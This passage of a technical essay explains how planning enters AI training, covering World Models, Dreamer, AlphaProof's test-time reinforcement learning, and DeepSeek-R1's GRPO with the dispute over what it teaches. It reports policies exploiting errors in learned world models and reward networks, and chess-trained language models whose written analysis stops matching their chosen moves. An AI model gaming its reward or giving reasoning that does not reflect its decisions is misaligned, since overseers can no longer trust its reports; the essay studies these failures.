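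In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some episodes, kept the imaginary monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made the fireball disappear. These tricks don't work in the real game. The controller had an unusual advantage because its inputs included the world model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to a game engine's memory.

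They could make the dream more or less random with a temperature setting, and trained controllers at five temperatures:

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random averaged 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the dream had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the model had stopped producing fireballs whatever the controller did, so the controller had nothing to dodge and wasn't really cheating. Exploiting the model and training in a dream without fireballs are different failures, but neither would show up in the training score, because the same faulty model produced that score.

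More randomness made the tricks less reliable and forced the controller to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the dream too hard to learn from. The best setting was 1.15, but choosing it required scores from the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller with an evolution strategy rather than gradient descent, trying out many versions of its weights in the dream. Unlike Dreamer, this procedure predicted how a controller with particular weights would perform before anyone used it in the game, so in that limited sense it looked ahead over changes to the weights. It did not predict how a change would affect later training, and because its predictions came from the dream, it favoured the weights that best exploited the dream.

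### Whose prediction the policy follows

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to determine who has won, even inside its search, while Dreamer's world model predicts rewards as well as events. Engineers still choose what to reward, for example by awarding a point for an iron pickaxe. But the actor trains on the model's estimate of when it would earn that point, and it follows this estimate even where the estimate is wrong.

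Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derived a limit on the resulting damage. If the predicted reward is off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ per step and the predicted next situation by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$, the difference between a policy's return in the model and its real return is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}+\frac{m L_r}{1-m L_f}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right),\qquad m=\gamma\,(1+L_\pi)$$

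The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ measure how sharply the next situation, the reward and the policy's action can change when their inputs change slightly. The formula requires $m L_f$ to be below 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, $L_f=0.8$, $L_r=1$ and $L_\pi=0.25$, an error of 0.01 in the reward can change the return by at most 0.1, while an error of the same size in the next situation can change it by at most 1.1. An error in the next situation can do more harm because every later prediction builds on it. In tests the limit always held, but it was typically about 65 times larger than the actual difference.

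The errors in this formula are worst-case errors, and a model can be accurate on average but badly wrong in situations that were rare in its training data. Training pushes the policy towards such situations whenever the error makes them look rewarding. More practice doesn't solve the problem, because, as Timor and colleagues prove, averaging over more trajectories removes random noise in the rewards but leaves any systematic error in the gradient.

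Contact with the real task does help. DreamerV3 keeps playing while it trains, so a policy that exploits a flaw in the model will try the same trick in the real game, fail, and produce data that can correct the model. Dyna shows that this doesn't always work. When Sutton blocked the path that his programs had learned, one version earned almost nothing for the remaining 2,000 steps, while two others found the detour after about 800. He gave one of those two an extra reward for actions it hadn't tried for a long time. Only that version later discovered a new shortcut, because the reward made it plan routes to places where its model might be out of date. But Sutton, rather than the program, foresaw that the model would need checking and added the extra reward.

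Because Dreamer 4 has no contact with the real game during training, Hafner and colleagues penalised the policy for moving away from the behaviour it had learned from human players, which keeps it nearer to situations in the world model's training data. MuZero's priors have a similar effect on its search. The researchers also filled half of the training data with sequences in which players completed a task, but kept these out of the world model's prediction training, since it might otherwise have learned to predict success too often. The policy update uses only whether an imagined return was above or below the critic's estimate, not by how much. This was meant to balance tasks with different reward scales, but it also means that a greatly exaggerated return reinforces the action that led to it no more than a slightly exaggerated one.

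## AlphaProof: training started in order to solve one problem

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems, applies AlphaZero's loop of search and training to mathematics (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A policy that trains in a learned model can exploit the model's mistakes, but AlphaProof largely avoids this because its environment checks every step exactly. Unlike the earlier programs, when AlphaProof can't prove a theorem, it can train a copy of its network on related theorems until the copy finds a proof.

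### Proof as a one-player game

The environment is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. An unfinished proof has one or more goals, which are statements still to prove. The prover enters a short command called a tactic, such as an instruction to use induction, and Lean either rejects it or replaces the current goal with whatever is left to prove. When no goals remain, a small core program checks the whole proof.

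AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. It reads the current goals as text, proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. The tree search resembles AlphaZero's, with tactics in place of moves. But a Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves, while a tactic can be almost any string of text, so the search can't list them all. Instead, the network generates six candidates for each new position, and Lean discards those that fail. If the search keeps returning to a position, the network generates six more. With the settings Hubert and colleagues list, this happens after about 2,150 visits and again after about 6,800.

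Some tactics split a goal into several. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an inductive step, and the proof needs both. The reward is −1 per tactic, but when a goal splits, only the longest branch counts toward the return. Suppose one tactic splits a theorem into two goals that take 20 more tactics in total. The return is −11 if each goal takes 10, but −20 if one takes 1 and the other takes 19. The network therefore learns to prefer splits into goals of similar difficulty.

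The search converts the estimated value $V$, which is minus the number of steps left, into a score between 0 and 1:

$$Q=\gamma^{-V-1},\qquad \gamma=0.99$$

A goal that needs two more steps scores 0.99 and one that needs twenty scores 0.83. The search favours high scores when choosing between tactics, since one working tactic is enough. When it chooses between goals that all need proofs, it replaces $Q$ with $1-Q$ to favour the hardest. This saves effort, because proofs of the easy goals are useless if the hard one is unprovable.

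AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent replies. AlphaProof has no opponent and never commits to a tactic, so it can grow a single tree until it finds a proof or runs out of simulations.

### Eighty million exercises

AlphaZero generates all its training games from the opening position, but a prover needs a supply of statements, and people had written relatively few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. This produced about 80 million formal statements, many for each problem. The translator got only 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems right at the first attempt, but AlphaProof can still train on a mistranslated problem by trying to prove or disprove it.

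The network first learned from a large collection of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 steps of human-written Lean proofs. In the main reinforcement learning stage, a scheduling program called the matchmaker assigned statements to AlphaProof and randomly chose whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. The matchmaker gave full weight to new statements and to those AlphaProof solved only some of the time. A statement AlphaProof had repeatedly failed to solve got a tenth of that weight, and one it had proved twelve times in a row got a thousandth.

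Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof discards failed attempts and trains its network only on finished proofs and disproofs. At each step of a proof, the policy learns to reproduce the tactic that worked, and the value function learns to predict the number of steps left.

Over time, the network learned much of what the search had been finding. By the end of the main stage, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem, which earlier versions couldn't do even with far more search. But the network learned only from successful searches, so a thousand failed searches for a proof would leave its weights unchanged.

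### Test-time reinforcement learning

Hubert and colleagues' remedy is to supplement the hard theorem with easier or related ones. Gemini writes these variants, drawing on 791 worked examples. It may simplify the theorem, generalise it, look for an analogy, or propose a lemma or an intermediate step of a possible proof. In *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2024) relays examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli: the system might try the statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. Another program systematically changes the theorem's assumptions and conclusion.

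Lean removes variants that aren't valid statements. The more promising of those that remain, such as those whose text closely resembles the original theorem, serve as starting points for further variants. Up to fifteen rounds of this produce hundreds of thousands of variants.

The system then copies the trained network and runs the copy through the main training loop again, with only the target theorem and its variants as exercises. The search budget for each statement starts small and doubles with every recent failure on that statement. Seven failures therefore multiply the budget by 128, compared with 3 in the main stage, where it grew by 17% per failure. Each proof of a variant becomes training data, and the updated network attempts the other variants and the target. Once the network proves the target, the matchmaker stops assigning the target and its variants.

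This might work better than a longer search because training records which goals are solvable and how, and every later search can use that record. Before DeepMind had published the details, Rute argued that separate searches waste effort because they don't share what they find. Even within a single search tree, one branch may struggle with a goal similar to one that another branch has already struggled with.

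### The 2024 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. The researchers stopped the main training and froze all settings before the problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones by disproving them. Within ten minutes per candidate, it eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

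AlphaProof proved these three problems after two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning on each. It failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Only five contestants solved problem 6. Contestants had nine hours for the whole contest, so the comparison with human medallists covers the quality of the solutions but not the time taken.

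### How much the extra training added

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems with different amounts of computing per problem. They measured the computing as the time it would take on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

| Method and computing per problem | High-school contests (miniF2F) | Past IMO problems | Putnam (undergraduate contest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
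| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the two harder sets, test-time training added about 15 percentage points to the best result from search. The gain on IMO problems was largest in algebra, where the solve rate rose from 53% to 73%, and smallest in combinatorics, where it rose from 14% to 20%.

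But the last row used a thousand times as much compute as the second. Increasing search alone from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a factor of 360, had already added 10 to 12 points. That is 4 to 4.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 5 to 5.5 for the step from 12 TPU-hours of search to the longest test-time training. Hubert and colleagues say that test-time training often finds proofs that more search wouldn't. That may well be true, but the table has no 500-TPU-day search run for comparison.

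*Aristotle* (2025), by the Harmonic Team, provides somewhat better evidence. It describes a different prover, which searches for Lean proofs and, if the main problem remains unsolved, retrains on what it found during the attempts. With the same search budget, the retrained model solved difficult problems that the original couldn't, though that budget doesn't include the compute used for retraining. Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, a gold-medal result.

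AlphaProof's main training stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating the problems took another 100,000. At 500 TPU-days per problem, test-time training on the benchmark of 258 past IMO problems used about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training stage. For the benchmarks, the researchers also pooled the variants of many theorems and trained on them together, so part of the gain could come from one theorem's variants helping the network prove another.

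### Learning as a means

AlphaZero's training produces a policy that can play any number of games, and it doesn't update the policy to win any particular one. Test-time reinforcement learning starts with a particular theorem and updates the network's weights to prove it. Once a proof is found, the specialised network is no longer needed.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, build a method called TTT-Discover on this difference. It trains a language model on one scientific or engineering problem, such as making a piece of code run faster. In ordinary reinforcement learning the policy is the product, they note, but here it is "merely a means towards this end". A policy that usually fails is fine if it produces one outstanding solution. They therefore replace the average reward with

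$$J_\beta=\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward of a single attempt and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose one policy always earns 0.6, and another earns 1.0 once in a hundred attempts and 0.1 otherwise. The first has the better average, 0.6 against 0.109. With $\beta=20$, however, the first scores 12 and the second about 15.4, so training favours the gambler. In practice, $\beta$ changes during training, since a high value early on makes learning unstable. At a cost of about $500 per problem, the method improved the best known bound on a problem posed by Paul Erdős and more than halved the best human running time for a program on one type of graphics processor.

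AlphaProof's update rule has no such adjustment. A step from a proof of a variant counts as much as a step from a proof of the target, and the loss doesn't refer to the target. The target affects training only through the schedule, which determines what the variants look like and when training stops.

This makes AlphaProof harder to classify than a chess program. Seen from outside, the whole system practises on simpler cases and then comes back to the problem, as a person might when stuck. Hubert and colleagues say that the mathematician George Pólya's advice on problem-solving inspired the method. A person who sets a problem aside to practise is taking a step towards solving it, and changing AlphaProof's weights serves the same purpose.

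However, a person who practises on variants of a problem usually expects the practice to help. In AlphaProof, the tree search predicts what a tactic will do to a proof, and Lean calculates the result exactly. No component predicts how training on a variant will change the network or whether it will help solve the target. The engineers chose close textual resemblance between the variant and the target as a rough substitute for that prediction. The matchmaker responds to past successes and failures, which indicate which exercises are too easy or too hard, but not which would help with the target.

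The engineers also made the decision to train. They wrote the procedure, set the search budgets and the stopping rule, and intended the method for theorems on which search had failed. The system doesn't compare another week of practice with another week of search. Gemini has some influence, because it chooses which simplifications and lemmas to write down, and that choice could determine success or failure. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), an agent likewise picks its own practice problems from a large pool. But in both systems, people had already made the larger decision to train.

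People also set the standard of success by writing the theorem in Lean. Lean applies that standard correctly in all but rare cases, but Kripner and Straka (2026) found that the Lean interface of *NanoProof*, their open-source prover modelled on AlphaProof, had accepted invalid proofs. AlphaProof guards against this by checking every finished proof again separately. A more common problem is a formal statement that doesn't match what its author meant. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) found that a collection of formal conjectures contained a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing assumption, and their prover disproved that version.

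### Provers in late 2026

Moalla and colleagues' prover, which came after AlphaProof, uses no specially trained network, tree search or weight updates. A general-purpose language model writes a Lean proof, reads the error messages and tries again. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the prover solved 670 of the 672 problems in the full Putnam collection, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO. On a set of 100 research-level conjectures with known solutions, a cheap open model in the same loop matched AlphaProof's 50 solutions with a limit of about 30 cents per problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean.

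These loops can also do what Rute thought training was for by passing lessons from one attempt to the next as text, without changing the weights. After a failed submission, the model in Moalla and colleagues' system summarizes what it has proved, which approaches failed and which lemmas look useful, then starts again from that summary. One successful run went through 1,123 such summaries.

AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system, can use AlphaProof to fill gaps in proofs that a Gemini model writes. It has solved nine open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the simplest version, which used only Gemini and Lean's error messages, could also prove all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

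None of this shows how much test-time training helps by itself, because the newer language models are much stronger to begin with. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with tree search can compete with large general ones given the same amount of compute. Researchers are still developing methods that train on a single problem. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model suggests changes to a solution and a larger model makes them. Only the small model's weights are updated.

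## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning on reasoning traces

The general-purpose language models that have caught up with AlphaProof usually write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Developers train them to do this well by giving them questions with checkable answers and rewarding correct attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the best-known account of the method, describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's model of that name and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. (A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls R1 "quite influential".) The training loop has no simulator, value function or tree search (DeepSeek tried tree search and gave it up), so any looking ahead would have to be done by the model itself as it writes.

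### One group of eight

For R1-Zero, the simpler of the two models, DeepSeek began with a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and gave it questions from mathematics, programming and logic. DeepSeek instructed the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program compared the answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against test cases. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning and the answer were between the required markers. DeepSeek did not constrain what the reasoning contained. It also avoided using a neural network as the judge, because it had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

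The model wrote 16 traces for each question. The update rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scored each trace against the others for the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of trace $i$, $G$ is the number of traces in the group, and $A_i$ is the trace's advantage. Take a smaller group of eight in which two answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is

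$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.75)^2+6(0.25)^2}{8}}\approx 0.433$$

The two correct traces therefore have an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and the six wrong ones have −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the correct traces more likely, with weight 1.73, and every token in the wrong ones less likely, with weight 0.58. This is the REINFORCE step from the two-move example, with the group's average as the baseline. Two further terms keep the policy from changing too much at once.

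Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Every token in a trace gets the same advantage. Suppose one of the two correct traces goes straight to the solution and the other hits two dead ends first. Every token in both gets +1.73, including those in the dead ends. A trace that is correct until an error in its last line gets −0.58 on every token. Training can separate useful steps from useless ones only over many groups.

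Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe a similar loop for a model from Moonshot AI. They also subtract the group's average reward and use no value network. They see leaving it out as an advantage, because a value network would penalize a wrong step as soon as the model wrote it, even though the model can learn from recovering and reaching the right answer.

The procedure is search without planning because it only selects among finished attempts, like the sampling of sixty-four arithmetic answers in the first section. It also has no tree, since each of the eight traces runs from the question to its end without any information from the other seven. GRPO therefore never compares two continuations of the same partial trace the way AlphaZero's search compares two moves from the same position.

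R1-Zero went through 10,400 such updates, each based on 32 questions. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest for school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. The traces also grew much longer, although the reward said nothing about length. (R1 itself had extra stages. It started from thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and later learned from rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.)

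### Search written out as text

The argument that planning enters training rests on what the traces contain. In one of DeepSeek's examples, an intermediate version of R1-Zero is working on an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides twice, gets a quartic equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and returns to the original equation to go through the steps again.

A clearer example comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) quotes a model working on such a puzzle, "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Before giving an answer, the model calculated the result of an option, compared it with the target and rejected the option. This is planning by the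 definition used for chess programs, with the model's knowledge of arithmetic in place of the rules of the game. The reward for correctness depends only on the final answer, so the model can try as many options as the length limit allows.

Du and colleagues compare tree search with a language model's long reasoning, which they describe as an "implicit search". The partial solutions and value estimates in a search tree can also be written as one long text, in which an attempt is followed by a judgement of it, a return to an earlier point and another attempt. A language model that reads this text and writes the next entry performs the function of the planner, and the number of tokens corresponds to the number of simulations.

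Ordinary text gives a model few examples of this, as Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, explain with a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one of several points until it hits another, which then becomes the pivot, and so on for ever. The task is to show that some starting line will use every point as a pivot infinitely often. The published solution takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge. It starts with a line that has about half of the points on each side, and the reader can't see why until later. Yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that led nowhere, and those who succeeded experimented with drawings. Xiang and colleagues write the process as

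$$q\to z_1\to\dots\to z_K\to(s_1,\dots,s_n,a)$$

where $q$ is the question, the $s$ are the steps of the published solution and $a$ is the answer. The $z$ are the explorations that came first, which textbooks leave out. A model that learns only from the published steps has to produce the clever starting line from nowhere. The paper calls the missing part the Meta Chain-of-Thought (a chain of thought is another name for a reasoning trace) and argues that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write it out. Part of the evidence is a comparison on contest problems, in which older models wrote solutions about as long as human ones, while o1 had its largest lead on the hardest problems. This fits internal search, but extra computation of some other kind might explain it too.

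Xiang and colleagues also propose running a tree search on mathematical problems, recording the whole search as text, including dead ends, and training a language model on that text. In that scheme, a conventional planner would generate the training data. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such examples, so any planning in its traces came from the model.

AlphaZero's network trains only on the share of search visits each move received, so it learns to play well without searching. GRPO reinforces the whole reasoning trace, so the model learns to carry out the search as well as give the answer. This may be why R1-Zero's traces kept growing, while AlphaZero's raw network became less dependent on search.

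### What reaches the update

On the other side, the update receives the tokens of a trace, their probabilities and one number. It gives the same +1.73 to a trace that weighed four approaches and to one that guessed correctly. If a person had written the two correct traces, the calculation would not have looked any different. The lookahead in them also concerns the problem. A trace about square roots predicts what squaring will do to the equation, and says nothing about how an advantage of +1.73 will change the weights or which questions the model will then get wrong. (Language models can also reason about their own training, but solving an equation doesn't call for it.)

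Most of this applies equally to AlphaZero, so if AlphaZero's loop contains a planner, R1-Zero's does too, provided that the traces really do plan. But in AlphaZero the search makes the target better than the network's own first choice, whereas in R1-Zero the answer check does this. If two answers in a group of eight are right, favouring those two improves the policy whether or not the traces contain any planning. Planning helps earlier, by increasing the number of groups with at least one right answer.

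Gandhi and colleagues came close to running the experiment that removes planning. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning procedure. Both started similarly low, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. They then looked for four habits in the traces: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen had shown all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning.

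To test whether the habits caused the difference, they first trained Llama on Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces that displayed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Traces that displayed the habits but ended in a wrong answer worked just as well, so Llama had not simply memorised solutions. Empty traces, and traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, left Llama at about 30–35%, so extra length without searching did not help.

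The result comes from two models of modest size and a puzzle that rewards trying things out, so the contribution is probably smaller on other tasks. The experiment also shows how the update rule changes existing planning habits. In the Llama that had seen all four, reinforcement learning made checking and backtracking more common, and subgoals and working backwards less common. Gandhi and colleagues write that "reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories". Du and colleagues seem to have drawn a similar lesson, since they trained their model on examples of planning and reflection before they began reinforcement learning.

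### Whether training creates the planning

R1-Zero had no such preparation. That left open whether reinforcement learning had taught it to reason or had only brought out something the base model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the expected value is

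$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If training had only made good traces more frequent, the trained model would do better with one attempt and lose its lead as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. Yue and colleagues found that the base model actually overtook the trained model, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, with several model families of up to 32 billion weights. On one set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

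An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves each problem 5% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and the second only 0.1% of the time, so the average success rate for a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve both problems, while the trained model has only about a 23% chance of solving the second. The trained model's average is then 61%, compared with nearly 100% for the base model.

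Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest contest problems that a base model had solved, and in five of the six clear cases at least one trace was sound. Some of these were long and reflective, so the base model could already write the kind of reasoning that people credit to reinforcement learning. It also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's traces, though that test covered only two problems. Six update rules, including GRPO, gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's traces, however, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

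Yue and colleagues contrast this with games such as Go, where reinforcement learning found new strategies. Search is a plausible reason for the difference, though their experiments don't test it. AlphaZero's selection formula eventually makes the search try moves that the network rates as improbable, and a single search can make one of them the training target. GRPO can only reinforce traces that the model writes. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight traces will all fail 92% of the time.

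### Replies in 2026

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started from these failed groups. They looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they selected twenty of these problems, trained the model on a teacher's traces for them, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. A small amount of guidance was evidently enough to make a large difference, but the new reasoning came from the teacher, which is consistent with what Yue and colleagues had found about learning from a stronger model.

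Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct challenge that doesn't involve a teacher. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, they argue that the decline in pass@256 hides real gains. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the general name for this kind of training.) They followed the problems that a base model of 7 billion weights had failed to solve in 256 attempts. During standard training, a fair number of these became solvable, mostly early on, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

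Their explanation is that most of training goes to problems the model can already solve. A model that answers a problem correctly one time in eight is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, since the chance of failing every time is $(7/8)^{256}$, or about $10^{-15}$. Further updates on that problem can't raise pass@256, but they still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

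Chen and colleagues then restricted the updates to problems on which all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Such groups produce no update under GRPO, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the mean. This makes the failed traces less likely and everything else more likely, much as the single REINFORCE step made move two more likely without any evidence about it. A refined version raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three other benchmarks the change was between 0 and 0.4 points.

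The gains are therefore small, and "unsolvable" means only that 256 attempts failed. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail all 256 about 60% of the time, so some problems would seem to become solvable by chance. Chen and colleagues analyse this noise separately. Still, the falling average no longer shows that training adds nothing.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. The probability of getting a long argument right is roughly the product of the probabilities of getting each step right. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, a 40-step argument succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts, so 256 attempts will probably all fail. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in eight, even though the model has learned no new kind of step. On this account, training on problems the model can already solve can help it solve ones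 it previously couldn't in practice, because the training makes the shared steps more reliable.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, takes a similar view, that reinforcement learning sharpens what the base model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the limit of that model's competence. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites some theoretical support for this view, a proof that in many settings reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives the desired answers a reasonable probability.

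Studies of the networks' internal activity haven't settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and interprets them as behaviours that training created from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed what models were likely to write, but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true, because a model can acquire a new behaviour without changing how it represents those errors.

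### Better moves, worse analysis

So far the argument has assumed that a trace that looks like planning is planning. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*) could check this because they trained language models to analyse chess positions, where an engine can test each claim. They first taught two models with 8 billion weights a fixed format from 10,000 examples: three candidate moves, a likely continuation for each, the chances of winning, and a conclusion. They then trained the models using GRPO, with a reward based on the chosen move. In a third version, the reward also depended on whether the claims in the analysis were correct.

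| Measure | Format only | Reward for the move | Reward for move and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found, Qwen | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Best move found, Llama | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Continuation matches the engine's, Qwen | 32.3% | 18.3% | 37.6% |
| Continuation matches the engine's, Llama | 34.1% | 33.0% | 36.2% |
| Conclusion fits the model's own estimates, Qwen | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
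| Conclusion fits the model's own estimates, Llama | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |

The continuation is the part of the trace that looks ahead. When only the move earned a reward, both models found the best move more than twice as often as before, but one model's predictions of the continuation got much worse and the other's got slightly worse. Llama's conclusion contradicted its own estimates in nearly 70% of positions, so the written analysis wasn't determining the moves. The last column also supports this, since the corrected analysis barely improved the accuracy of the moves. The models may have looked ahead without writing it down, but the experiment didn't test this.

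The reward helps explain the result, because it came from another network that had learned to predict the probability of winning after a given move. Much of the foresight in this loop was therefore in that network, and the language model could learn which moves score well without working out why. R1-Zero's contest problems make this harder, because a model can rarely get the answer to a long calculation without doing the calculation somewhere.

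Kim and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, without the format, and varied the maximum length of its output. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it often went through the legal moves one after another without analysing them. Traces of 256 to 512 tokens led to the right move 86% of the time, and those of more than 1,024 tokens only 27%, though harder positions may also produce longer traces, so length may not be the cause. With a limit of 1,024, the model settled on traces of about 200 tokens and was roughly as accurate as with the 2,048 limit. With 512, it never settled on a successful strategy. Raising the limit led the model to a different shortcut, not to the deeper lookahead expected of a planner with a larger budget.

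The same happened to a lesser extent in school mathematics. Training that rewarded only the answer raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%. The share of correct arithmetic steps rose only from 63.8% to 65.8%, and the share of answers that agreed with the reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%.

### A planner among the sources of data

If reinforcement learning on reasoning traces adds a planner to training, it adds one only as a source of data. The update rule is still a policy gradient with a baseline, and it has no term for the alternatives a model considered or for what the model will do after the next step. People set the standard by providing the answers and test cases. A model may judge its own attempts as it writes, but those judgments don't enter the reward.

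AlphaZero's training improves the estimates that its selection formula uses but never changes the formula itself. In R1-Zero, the planner and the policy are the same network, so every update can also change how the model searches, including how soon it abandons an approach, how often it checks a result, and how long it continues before answering. No component predicts these changes or chooses them for their later effects. A habit becomes more common if it appears more often in rewarded traces than in the others for the same question, as backtracking did in Countdown. Likewise, if a shortcut earns the reward more reliably than looking ahead, GRPO will train the model to stop looking ahead.

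## DeepSearch: tree search inside language-model training

DeepSeek also tried to train a language model the way DeepMind had trained AlphaZero, and gave up. In 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning*, by Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, had proposed a similar approach to reproducing OpenAI's o1, in which search generates the training data because it finds better solutions than plain sampling. Its main example was AlphaGo Zero.

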